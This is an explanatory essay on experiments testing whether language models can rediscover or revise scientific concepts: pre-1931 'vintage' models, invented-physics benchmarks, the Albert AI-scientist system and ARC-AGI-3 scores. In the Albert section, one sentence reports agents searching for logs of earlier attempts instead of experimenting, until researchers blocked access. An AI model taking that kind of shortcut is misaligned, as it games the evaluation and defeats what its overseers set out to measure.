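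Telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge stopped earlier doesn't have the same effect as training one on old text, because the instruction does not reliably remove what the model learned later (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. This keeps a modern model from recalling the answer by name, but the model may still recognise the puzzle. A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier can't recognise a discovery made in 1936.

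### How later text gets in

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. The team chose this cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

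When asked who was president in 1936, an early version named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three laws from his New Deal. It got two of the dates wrong, but the laws could not have appeared in text from 1930. Levine and colleagues had built a filter to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but some got past it. The released model also learned a little about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

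Some of these leaks come from the dates in library catalogues. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a vintage model called TypewriterLM and found that an early version could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the answer to the journal of the US House of Representatives. The catalogue dates the journal to 1789, when the series began, so the filter accepted every later volume. Other leaks come from editors' introductions, footnotes and library stamps. Modern software for reading scanned pages also sometimes invents modern facts while transcribing, so Levine and colleagues used older software, which misreads many more letters.

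To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several models about historical events. Under their strict criterion, the model had to give the right year and something true that the question hadn't mentioned. Under the relaxed criterion, it only needed the extra information. These are the percentages of events that the chat versions of three models knew:

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
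|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Leaks are therefore rare, though the smaller models know so little about any period that the test could easily miss some. A few leaked facts about Roosevelt hardly matter in an experiment on another subject, but leaks matter much more when an experiment tests whether a model can rediscover a famous theory, since one leaked encyclopaedia article could contain the whole answer.

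Later ideas can also enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. The talkie team took its first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's answers and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues admit that this shapes the model in anachronistic ways, and a smaller version answered in bulleted lists after the process.

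### Python for a model from 1930

The first digital computers appeared after talkie's cutoff, and Python dates from 1991. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from OpenAI, to test whether a vintage model could learn to program from its context. Each problem gives the start of a program and describes what it should do, and a computer checks the model's completion by running it. The prompt also contained a few randomly chosen Python programs as examples.

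They tested vintage models of various sizes, each alongside a "modern twin" with the same architecture but trained on web text, including code. The full-sized talkie and its twin also used the same amount of computation in training.

A model got credit for a problem if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. That is a generous measure. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

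1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of credit for the problem |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 99% |

Levine and colleagues' chart of the scores ends at 25%, so even the modern twins solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. The vintage models did far worse, though they improved slowly with more training. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

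The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt contained the program for encoding and asked for one that decodes. If a is 0, b is 1 and so on up to z, which is 25, the encoding rule is

new position = (old position + 5) mod 26

"Mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so letters shifted past z wrap around to the start of the alphabet. The letter y is at position 24, and 24 + 5 = 29, which leaves 3, so y becomes d. Decoding subtracts 5, so d gives 3 − 5 = −2. In Python, −2 mod 26 is 24, the position of y. The vintage model copied the encoding program and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

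It may, but luck is also a plausible explanation. The encoding program contains three plus or minus signs, because it also converts letters to numbers and back. Changing the sign before the 5 gives a correct decoder, while changing either of the others breaks the program. Suppose a model with no idea of inverses copies the program and flips one of the three signs at random in one attempt out of fifty. It would flip the right sign once in 150 attempts on average, and would have about a 49% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. The number of correct attempts would help settle this, but Levine and colleagues don't report it. A better test would give the model many such pairs, some of which need a different change, and count how often its first answer is right.

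Even writing a reliable decoder would not require a new primitive concept. People wrote about ciphers long before 1930, and any arithmetic textbook explains that subtraction undoes addition. Talkie lacks the notation and the idea of a machine that carries out written instructions of any kind, but someone could probably explain both to an engineer of 1930 in an afternoon. Python is therefore a fair test of learning definable concepts, though the vintage models have had little success on it so far.

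They are also weak models by current standards, and much of this weakness comes from the quality of their training text. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on pages transcribed by conventional software gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The modern twin was trained on clean text as well as code, so its lead over talkie doesn't come only from having seen programs before.

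In April 2026 the team was training a GPT-3-level vintage model, which it hoped to release that summer. The model does not seem to have been released, so there are no scores for it. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### Quantum theory and relativity from a pre-1900 model

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an earlier cutoff so that both quantum theory and relativity would be new to the model. As part of a project called Machina Mirabilis, Hla trained GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens, less than a tenth of talkie's text. In prompts, Hla described observations that later led physicists to these theories and asked the model to explain them.

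One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is a continuous wave, brighter light should throw the electrons out with more energy. In fact, brighter light releases more electrons, but each has no more energy than before. Only light of a higher frequency, such as violet instead of red, increases their energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size

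E = hf

where f is the frequency and h is a constant. An electron absorbs one packet and spends some of it, W, escaping from the metal, so it leaves with at most hf − W. Brighter light contains more packets of the same size.

Philip Ball reported on Hla's experiment in the journal *Nature*, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarizes it for a Chinese newspaper. GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but most of its answers failed. According to 张, the model could produce plausible-sounding physics, but it was usually imitating old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

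The good answer is less impressive than it looks. "Independent pulses" leaves out the connection between energy and frequency, which is needed to explain why dim violet light can release electrons when bright red light can't. "Pulses" may also be an old term. Huygens described light as pulses in the seventeenth century, Newton thought it consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century books on optics discuss both. Hla had doubts about how the answers were graded, and a generous grader could call this one a rediscovery of the photon while a strict one could call it a phrase from an old textbook.

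Such phrases may also have come from GPT-1900's instruction training. Luo and colleagues point out that the model learned to follow instructions from responses that a modern language model had written freely. Even if those responses never mentioned quantum theory, GPT-1900 could have picked up a modern way of explaining physics from them.

On relativity, the model fell back on the ether, the invisible medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it by comparing light that travelled along the direction of motion with light that travelled across it. For a path of length L and a speed v through the ether, the two round trips should take

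along: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

across: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, for example, the trip along the motion should take 1.56 times as long as it would at rest, and the trip across it 1.25 times. Michelson and Morley found no such difference. As Asimov Press recounts in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, many physicists kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it get shorter in the direction of motion. If the path shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), which is 0.8 in the example, 1.56 becomes 1.25 and the difference disappears.

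A well-read physicist of 1899 would thus have given an answer that appeals to the ether. Lorentz's proposal fits the measurements as well as Einstein's theory does, so the observations in the prompt can't lead a model to favor Einstein's theory. The model would have to favor it for some other reason, such as simplicity, against almost all of its training text.

GPT-1900 probably couldn't have weighed such considerations, because it is a very weak model. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, on which guessing would score about 25%:

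| Model | Text up to | Weights (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Modern wording accounts for some of the difference. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate common-sense test in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36% and the modern models' scores fell. But GPT-1900 guesses at the harder school questions, so it was never likely to invent quantum theory, and its failure to do so is weak evidence of what language models in general can do.

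### The 1911 proposal

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed the same kind of experiment for a much stronger model. Developers would train the model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thinks this would be a test of general intelligence. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, he described a version in May 2026 with a cutoff before 1905 and special relativity as the target, and said that current systems "clearly can't" pass.

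Besides a cutoff date, a fair test would need someone other than the developers to choose the discovery, ideally without telling them which one, and to check the training text for leaks. The model should be able to ask for the results of any experiment that was possible at the time. The hardest part is writing the question, because we now know which of the many puzzling observations mattered, and a prompt that mentions only those solves much of the problem for the model. Hla's prompts gave a lot of this kind of help, including Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a sealed elevator who can't tell whether the force on their feet comes from gravity or from the elevator speeding up.

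The cutoff date matters too. Einstein had the elevator idea in 1907 and published it in a review article on relativity. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore learn from its training data that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects, provided the data included German physics journals. It would still have the formidable task of working out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and finding the equations, but it would start with the concept usually considered Einstein's greatest leap.

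The version with special relativity is a purer test of concept revision, because most of the mathematics existed before 1905. The theory's equation for time is

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for someone at rest, and t′ is its time for someone moving at speed v. Suppose a traveller moves at 60% of the speed of light for ten hours, as measured by the person at rest. The traveller's position is x = vt, so the top of the fraction is 10 × (1 − 0.36) = 6.4 hours. The bottom is 0.8, so t′ is 8 hours. Henri Poincaré called t′ "fictitious time" and treated it as useful in calculations. Einstein took it to be the actual time, so the traveller's clock shows eight hours and the traveller ages eight hours.

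A model could write down this equation correctly without understanding the new concept. A grader would do better to ask how old the traveller is on returning, or whether two people can disagree about which of two events happened first and both be right. Someone who still believes in a single universal time would answer those questions differently.

The writer Robin Sloan wonders whether general relativity is too hard a target. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (2026), Sloan suggests instead the insight in Claude Shannon's master's thesis of the late 1930s, that electric circuits correspond to George Boole's logic. Current passes through two switches in a row only if both are closed, which is the logical "and". It passes through two switches side by side if either is closed, which is "or". Every part of this was familiar in 1930 except the connection. When Sloan asked talkie whether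 circuits might correspond to Boole's logic, it replied "I think not" and added that electricity could not illustrate logic.

The question already supplied the connection, so talkie only had to work out why it might hold. This was also a single answer, and Sloan calls the test unfair because nobody had trained talkie to reason at length before replying, which current models depend on heavily.

### Can language models make the leap?

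Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's own company, argues that size and training aren't the problem. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Damp matches give a simple illustration:

| Inference | Starts from | Reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Damp matches don't light, and this match is damp | This match won't light |
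| Induction | Many damp matches, none of which lit | Damp matches don't light |
| Abduction | This match surprisingly didn't light | Perhaps it is damp |

Abduction can also produce a new rule, and Zahavy thinks science depends on it at its most creative moments. In Zahavy's view, language models are good at induction and getting very good at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

Zahavy's example is general relativity. Induction couldn't have produced it, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. Physicists knew of one discrepancy, a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, and attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because it derives consequences from axioms, and the axioms were missing. According to Zahavy, Einstein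 found them by imagining what it feels like to fall and to stand in an accelerating elevator. A language model has only people's descriptions of such experiences. Zahavy concludes that these models are structurally incapable of the leap and need to be combined with simulations of the physical world in which they can act.

Zahavy claims only that a language model couldn't come up with Einstein's physical assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a model given those assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. Zahavy also accepts that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's theory and the theory of electromagnetism, which prompted Einstein's work.

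This resembles Fodor's argument that learning can't add primitive concepts, and it is open to a similar reply. The central assumption, the equivalence principle, is that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Anyone with the concepts of gravity, acceleration and sameness can state it, so it can be built from the concepts of ordinary physics. A model can express it without any new sensation, but still needs a reason to consider it.

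Text could supply one. In Newton's theory, gravity pulls on an object of gravitational mass m_g with a force m_g g, and the object's inertial mass m_i determines how much that force accelerates it:

a = (m_g / m_i) g

Experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to within about one part in a billion, so everything falls with the same acceleration g. Everything also appears to fall at the same rate inside an accelerating elevator, because the floor is really what is moving. A reader who compares the two descriptions can notice that they match and that this match is a coincidence in Newton's theory. Bodily experience doesn't seem to be what was missing, since every physicist before 1907 had it and almost none drew the conclusion.

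Hla's experiment doesn't support Zahavy's diagnosis either. The prompt described the elevator, so the model didn't have to imagine it, and it still failed. But GPT-1900 would surely have failed at the deductive part too, which Zahavy thinks language models can do. When a model is too weak to do any part of a task, we can't tell from its failure which part is impossible for language models in general.

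Evidence from stronger models points the other way, though none of it involves a new physical theory. Zahavy mentions ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, as an existing test of abduction. The strongest models now solve nearly all the puzzles in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. In May 2026 an AI system also refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, regards this as real conceptual progress, because the system introduced some small new abstractions along the way. Mullainathan adds that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, and was not making a leap like Einstein's. (Zahavy limits the demand for physical simulation to the physical sciences, so a result in mathematics doesn't refute that part of the argument.)

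Zahavy's argument still holds on one point, that a model lacks a signal showing which ideas to pursue. In mathematics, a system can check whether a proof works, and in ARC it can check a rule against the examples. But in 1907 the equivalence principle explained little that Newton's theory didn't, and the best evidence for general relativity came years after Einstein had finished it. A model could list the principle among thousands of other speculations with no good way to tell that it was the one to spend eight years on. Scientists face the same difficulty, and it is an open question whether a model that had read enough about how physicists choose their problems would do any better.

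A large vintage model with the reasoning training that modern models get would be a much better test, but there may not be enough old text to build one. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which should be enough to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Less text is available for earlier cutoffs. Luo and colleagues gathered 54 billion tokens of English for their 1913 model, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion. Adding German and French text would help, particularly for physics, and so would better transcription. But every added source has to be checked for later text, and a larger model will learn more from any that the checks miss.

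## Working out the laws of an invented physics

A vintage model was not trained on the theory it has to find. The opposite experiment gives a modern model, which has learned physics well, a description of a world where that physics is false. This tests concept revision, because the model can keep familiar ideas such as pushing and heaviness but has to change what follows from them.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three worlds, two invented and one based on Aristotle's physics.

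### A world where a push sets the speed

In Newton's physics, a force F gives an object of mass m an acceleration a:

F = ma

If nothing resists the motion, a steady push makes the object go faster and faster, and it keeps moving after the push ends. In the simplest of the three worlds, force sets speed instead:

F = mv

A steady push now gives a steady speed v from the first instant, and the object stops when the push stops.

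The models read twelve plain observations, of the kind an eyewitness might make, but never saw this equation. A block under a steady pull moves at a constant speed and stops the moment the pull ends. Pulling twice as hard doubles the speed, and a block twice as heavy moves half as fast. A boulder and a pebble fall side by side at the same constant speed. A stone let go from a moving hand drops straight down. The block behaves the same in open space, touching nothing, and things fall at the same speed in a jar with no air in it, so a model can't keep Newton's law by blaming friction or air for the constant speed.

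Suppose everything in the invented world falls at a constant 10 metres per second, so that an object falls a distance s = vt in time t. In our world, without air, an object dropped from rest falls s = ½gt², where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. The two laws give different answers to simple questions, such as how far an object falls in one second.

| Height of tower | Fall time, invented world | Fall time, our world |
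|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 40 m | 4.0 s | 2.9 s |
| 80 m | 8.0 s | 4.0 s |

One of Zhang's test questions is how doubling the height from which an object falls changes the time it takes to land. The time doubles in the invented world, where F = mv, but increases by a factor of only √2, about 1.4, in ours, where F = ma. Another question compares how far a block pushed with constant force travels in twenty seconds and in ten. In twenty seconds it goes twice as far under F = mv and, if it starts from rest, four times as far under F = ma.

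### Four stages in separate sessions

Each trial had four stages:

1. Induction: the model reads the observations and proposes the smallest set of rules that explains them all.
2. Formulation: it rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them, saying where each one holds.
3. Prediction: it uses the rewritten rules to answer five questions about new situations.
4. Review: it rereads its earlier answers and looks for mistakes.

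Every stage ran in a fresh session. The model received only the final text of the previous stage (or of all three previous stages, for the review), without the reasoning that had produced it. It could therefore use what it had worked out about the new world only if that text included it.

In the induction stage, the model could not use the words "velocity", "acceleration", "inertia", "momentum", "mass", "gravity", "friction" or "energy", name a physicist, or write F = ma. Even "there is no acceleration" counted as a failure. The ban was meant to stop models from reciting textbook physics, but it also meant a model could fail because of its word choice.

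The rules then had to meet six conditions. The last column gives the observations that bear most directly on each:

| Condition | Observations |
|---|---|
| The push acting now sets a body's pace | 1, 3, 7 |
| A greater push gives a greater pace | 4 |
| The same push moves a heavier body more slowly | 5 |
| A body is at full pace at once and stops at once | 2, 3 |
| All bodies fall at one unchanging pace | 10, 12 |
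| Pushes in the same direction add, and opposite pushes subtract | 8, 9 |

Some claims meant automatic failure, for example that a body coasts after a push or that some hidden resistance holds it back. A separate check tested whether the rules were well organised, with not too many of them, no duplicates, and some indication of which followed from which. To pass a trial, a model had to pass this check and the first three stages, including all five predictions. The review didn't count towards the result.

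### Pass rates

Each model had five trials in each world:

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

For F = mv, the overall figure makes the models look worse at physics than they were. GPT-5.5 passed all three stages in all five trials, but three of those trials still failed overall, only because its rules were badly organised. Claude always found the right rules but twice dropped or distorted one when rewriting them.

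Gemini's rules failed in four trials, and Zhang says the model had reintroduced F = ma. Yet in three of those four it answered all five prediction questions correctly, which a model working from F = ma couldn't do. Some of its rules may have failed for a smaller fault, such as using a banned word. Across the three models, all five predictions were right in 14 of the 15 trials. I think the predictions are the better measure of whether a model can reason with the altered notion of force, and by that measure all three clearly can.

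The revision was fairly easy, though, because the observations come close to stating the six conditions outright. The model mostly had to summarise the observations and retain the summary. The altered law is also familiar. Textbooks often summarise Aristotle's view of pushed objects as force being proportional to speed, and physics teachers write about pupils who believe it. Something similar is true of swimming bacteria, which stop moving almost as soon as they stop swimming because the drag of the water matters so much more than inertia. A model's training data covers all of this, and "force is what sets speed" uses only concepts the model already has.

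### Aristotle's physics

The Aristotelian world is a less useful test. Its twelve observations include an iron ball landing before a dried pea, a cart that stops soon after its pusher lets go, smoke that rises, and an arrow that keeps flying after it leaves the bow. The rules had to include the principles that heavier bodies fall faster and that some substances rise on their own.

Aristotle's physics is certainly in the training data, usually described as wrong. Zhang chose it partly for that reason, to see whether a model could set that judgment aside. But all twelve observations are also true in our world, and Newton's physics explains them once air resistance and friction are taken into account. A model that gave a Newtonian explanation was therefore breaking the instructions without ignoring any evidence.

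Two of the prediction questions require some knowledge of Aristotle. One asks what a feather does in a chamber with no air. The correct answer is that such a chamber is impossible, because Aristotle denied that a vacuum could exist, but nothing in the observations suggests this. Claude failed one trial by predicting that the feather would fall straight down. The other question is about the arrow, and the expected answer is that air rushes round behind it and pushes it along. A model without knowledge of Aristotle would be unlikely to give that answer, so contamination probably helps here.

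### Right direction, wrong ratio

In Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, with no friction or other cause. Three of its ten observations contain numbers. A weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, sealed hot water cools from 353 to 319 kelvin in 10 seconds, and a spinning top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds. All three match a factor of about 0.99 per second.

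The models most often failed the induction stage because they didn't see that a single rate covers everything. Over the 15 trials, they made 60 numerical predictions. All had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong amount, and Zhang traces these errors to standard physics. Typically, a model had written down the 1% rule correctly but then calculated as though energy were the quantity that decayed.

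In ordinary physics the energy of a swing or a spin is proportional to the square of its size, while the heat energy of water is roughly proportional to its absolute temperature. If energy loses 1% per second, a swing loses only about half a percent. This is what each approach would give for three of the test questions:

| Question | The quantity loses 1% per second | Its energy loses 1% per second |
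|---|---|---|
| Pendulum at 10°, after 30 s | 7.4° | 8.6° |
| Flywheel at 200 rad/s, after 100 s | 73 rad/s | 121 rad/s |
| Tea at 400 K, after 60 s | 219 K | 219 K |

The energy version contradicts the observations, since it would leave the spinning top at about 78 radians per second instead of 60.5. So a model can state a new rule and still calculate with an old one, much as Carey's pupils can learn the words of a lesson on fractions and still treat fractions as counting numbers. Getting the direction of change right is a weak test by comparison, because everything in this world shrinks and the model states this in its own rules.

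There are two reasons not to make too much of the 23 errors. First, none of the 45 numerical predictions in the F = mv world had this fault, so it isn't a general habit of these models. Second, Decay World's rule isn't fully consistent. The height a pendulum's bob reaches is proportional to the square of the angle, so if the angle loses 1% per second, the height must lose 2%, and height is just as measurable. The fourth numerical question, about a marble circling a heavy sphere at a distance of one metre, has the same problem. The expected answer is that the distance shrinks to 0.55 metres in a minute. But the observations include no figure for orbits, and they do include moving objects that slow down with nothing touching them. If the marble's motion loses 1% per second and the sphere's pull is ordinary, the distance shrinks by 2% per second, to 0.30 metres. Some of the 23 errors could be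 reasonable inferences like this one.

### How far to trust the study

In the review stage, models usually missed their own mistakes. Among trials with an error in the first three stages, they reported no error in 5 of 6 for F = mv, 7 of 9 for Aristotle's physics and 10 of 15 for Decay World. They were prompted to check whether they had changed frameworks, brought in concepts the observations didn't support, or made predictions that didn't follow from their rules. Those checks should have caught the energy mistake but were less suited to catching an omitted rule. The models also didn't know the marking criteria. For both reasons, the figures probably overstate somewhat how bad the models were at finding their mistakes.

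Five trials per model are too few to tell whether Claude, with three passes, is better than GPT-5.5, with two. A model with an even chance of passing each trial would pass at most one or at least four of five trials more than a third of the time. The evidence that Gemini is weak at induction is stronger, because it found acceptable rules in 3 of 15 trials across the three worlds, compared with 13 for Claude and 12 for GPT-5.5.

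Language models also did the marking, with one Claude judge and one GPT judge. Their disagreement exceeded Zhang's preset 25% limit in every world, so a person decided the disputed cases. In an earlier round, the person sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes about Aristotle's physics but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 about F = mv, which gives reason to doubt both judges. In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes reported banned words that weren't in the answer. Nobody checked the cases where the judges agreed, and both may have made some of the same mistakes there.

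### Albert's five worlds

Zhang's models only read about their worlds, whereas Rowstron and Chadha (2026) let models experiment. Their paper, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, comes from ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It describes Albert, a system that divides the work among several agents running on the same model. After an Explorer has made the first measurements, a Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses one, and a Technician carries it out with simulated instruments. Whatever Albert learns has to be in its notes, and a Chronicler condenses the records when they get too long for the context. Albert works for up to 24 hours, or until the Director decides that the theory is complete.

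Albert worked in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. These are the numbers of rules found:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | all 5 | 2 |
| Cause and effect | all but one | all |
| Physics | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |
| Ecology | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |

GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of roughly 25 rules. Earlier models did much worse, and Rowstron and Chadha see a significant increase in ability over six months.

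The scoring was generous because it used the best of three runs in each world and didn't penalise false rules. A model that found three rules and made up two others scored the same as one that found three and stopped. But a partly correct rule earned nothing. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, until the researchers blocked access.

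ARIA sensibly keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't judge how strange the rules are. A chemistry in which two familiar properties are swapped would be much easier to work out than one that needs a new kind of property. Rowstron and Chadha leave open whether models can come up with ideas that go "against the canon", and worry that worlds built with the help of models may favour models.

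### When the altered law has to be found

Later studies are less encouraging than the F = mv world, mostly because the model has to find the change for itself. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) built 22 simulated worlds where a model could release particles and watch them move. The best of eleven models passed about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where the explanation involved something they couldn't see, such as hidden particles or an extra dimension. Those worlds are closer to Carey's placeholders or Kepler's *vis motrix* than a changed exponent is, because the model has to posit something before it can describe it.

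Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, tried to measure how much familiar laws get in the way. They paired each real law with an altered version and gave nine models four observations from one or the other. A model succeeded only if it wrote down exactly the right formula. The averages were:

| Source of the law | Real version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Classical science | 58.6% | 0% |
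| Papers from 2026, after the models' training | 21.3% | 8.9% |

The fall from 58.6% to zero overstates the effect, because a model can write a classical formula from memory, while four observations give little information about an unfamiliar one. If this were the only reason for the fall, altered classical laws should be about as hard to find as altered new ones, but they were harder. This is some evidence that knowing the original law is a handicap. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments, it found 16.7% of the altered new laws and 1.7% of the altered classical ones.

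Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, found more progress with longer investigations. They added new terms to published formulas and let models query a simulator. A model scores 50% if it recovers only the published formula and 100% if it also finds every new term. GPT-5.5 averaged 58% and GPT-6 averaged 72%, so the newer model found a good part of what had changed.

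All these prompts asked for a law, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and told them only to explore. Each altered room had one changed law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. GPT-6 Astra identified the law and backed it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the eleven other models never did. Some of them saw something odd happen and carried on with their original plan. When GPT-6 Astra was told that the laws might be unusual and given a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. Zhang's prompt had opened with a similar warning, so the results for F = mv don't show whether a model would notice by itself that the physics it knew no longer applied.

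## Unfamiliar games and unfamiliar rule books

Most of the invented worlds differed from ours in a law or two, so a model could start from the physics it knew. Two benchmarks from 2026 give it less to start from. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple video games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In CL-bench, it reads a long document, such as the laws of a fictional country, and has to apply it. Both benchmarks were designed to use rules that no model had seen in training. The strongest models now do very well on ARC-AGI-3, but the published scores on CL-bench are low.

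### Playing without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, designs tests that ordinary people can pass and AI systems find hard. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On every turn the model receives the current grid and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys, undoing its last move or clicking on a cell. The available actions vary from game to game, and nothing explains what they do. The grid changes only when the model acts, so quick reactions don't matter. The prompt is little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model's whole reply carries over to the next turn, so the model can write notes to itself.

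Anyone can play the 25 public games, and one of them, ls20, goes roughly like this:

1. The player sees a maze, a small block, a bar, a symbol in the corner of the screen and a similar symbol inside a walled square.
2. Four of the keys move the block, and the bar shrinks with each move. The player can guess that it controls the block and has a limited number of moves.
3. When the block crosses a certain mark on the floor, the symbol in the corner makes a quarter turn.
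4. Once the corner symbol matches the one in the square, the block can enter the square, and the level ends.
5. A player who runs out of moves loses one of three lives and starts the level again.

Later levels add marks that change the symbol in other ways, so the player must plan a route that makes the right changes in few enough moves. The first level is a tutorial that random key presses win about once in 355 tries. For harder levels, the foundation wanted random play to succeed less than once in 10,000 tries.

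### Comparing a model's moves with a person's

The foundation paid members of the public to try the games, ten people per game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, though many players failed at particular games.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions, fewest first, and takes the one in the middle, such as the third of five. If the number of people is even, it takes the slower of the middle two. If that person needed h actions and the model needed a, the model's score for the level is

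S = (min(1.15, h/a))²

Squaring makes waste expensive. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from hiding failures on others. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a game with five levels. These made-up figures show how a game's score comes about:

| Level | Weight | Person's actions | Model's actions | Level score | Adds to game score |
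|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 0% |

The model finished four of the five levels and scored about 34%. Only actions in the game count, so a model may reason for any length of time between moves. The final score is the average across games, and the main leaderboard uses 55 games that the foundation keeps private.

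### From under 1% to 79%

The best models of March 2026 could hardly play the games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. A model that finished only the tutorial level of each five-level game, using twice as many moves as a person, would have scored 1.7%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, in a run that cost $26,000. In November, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

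| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

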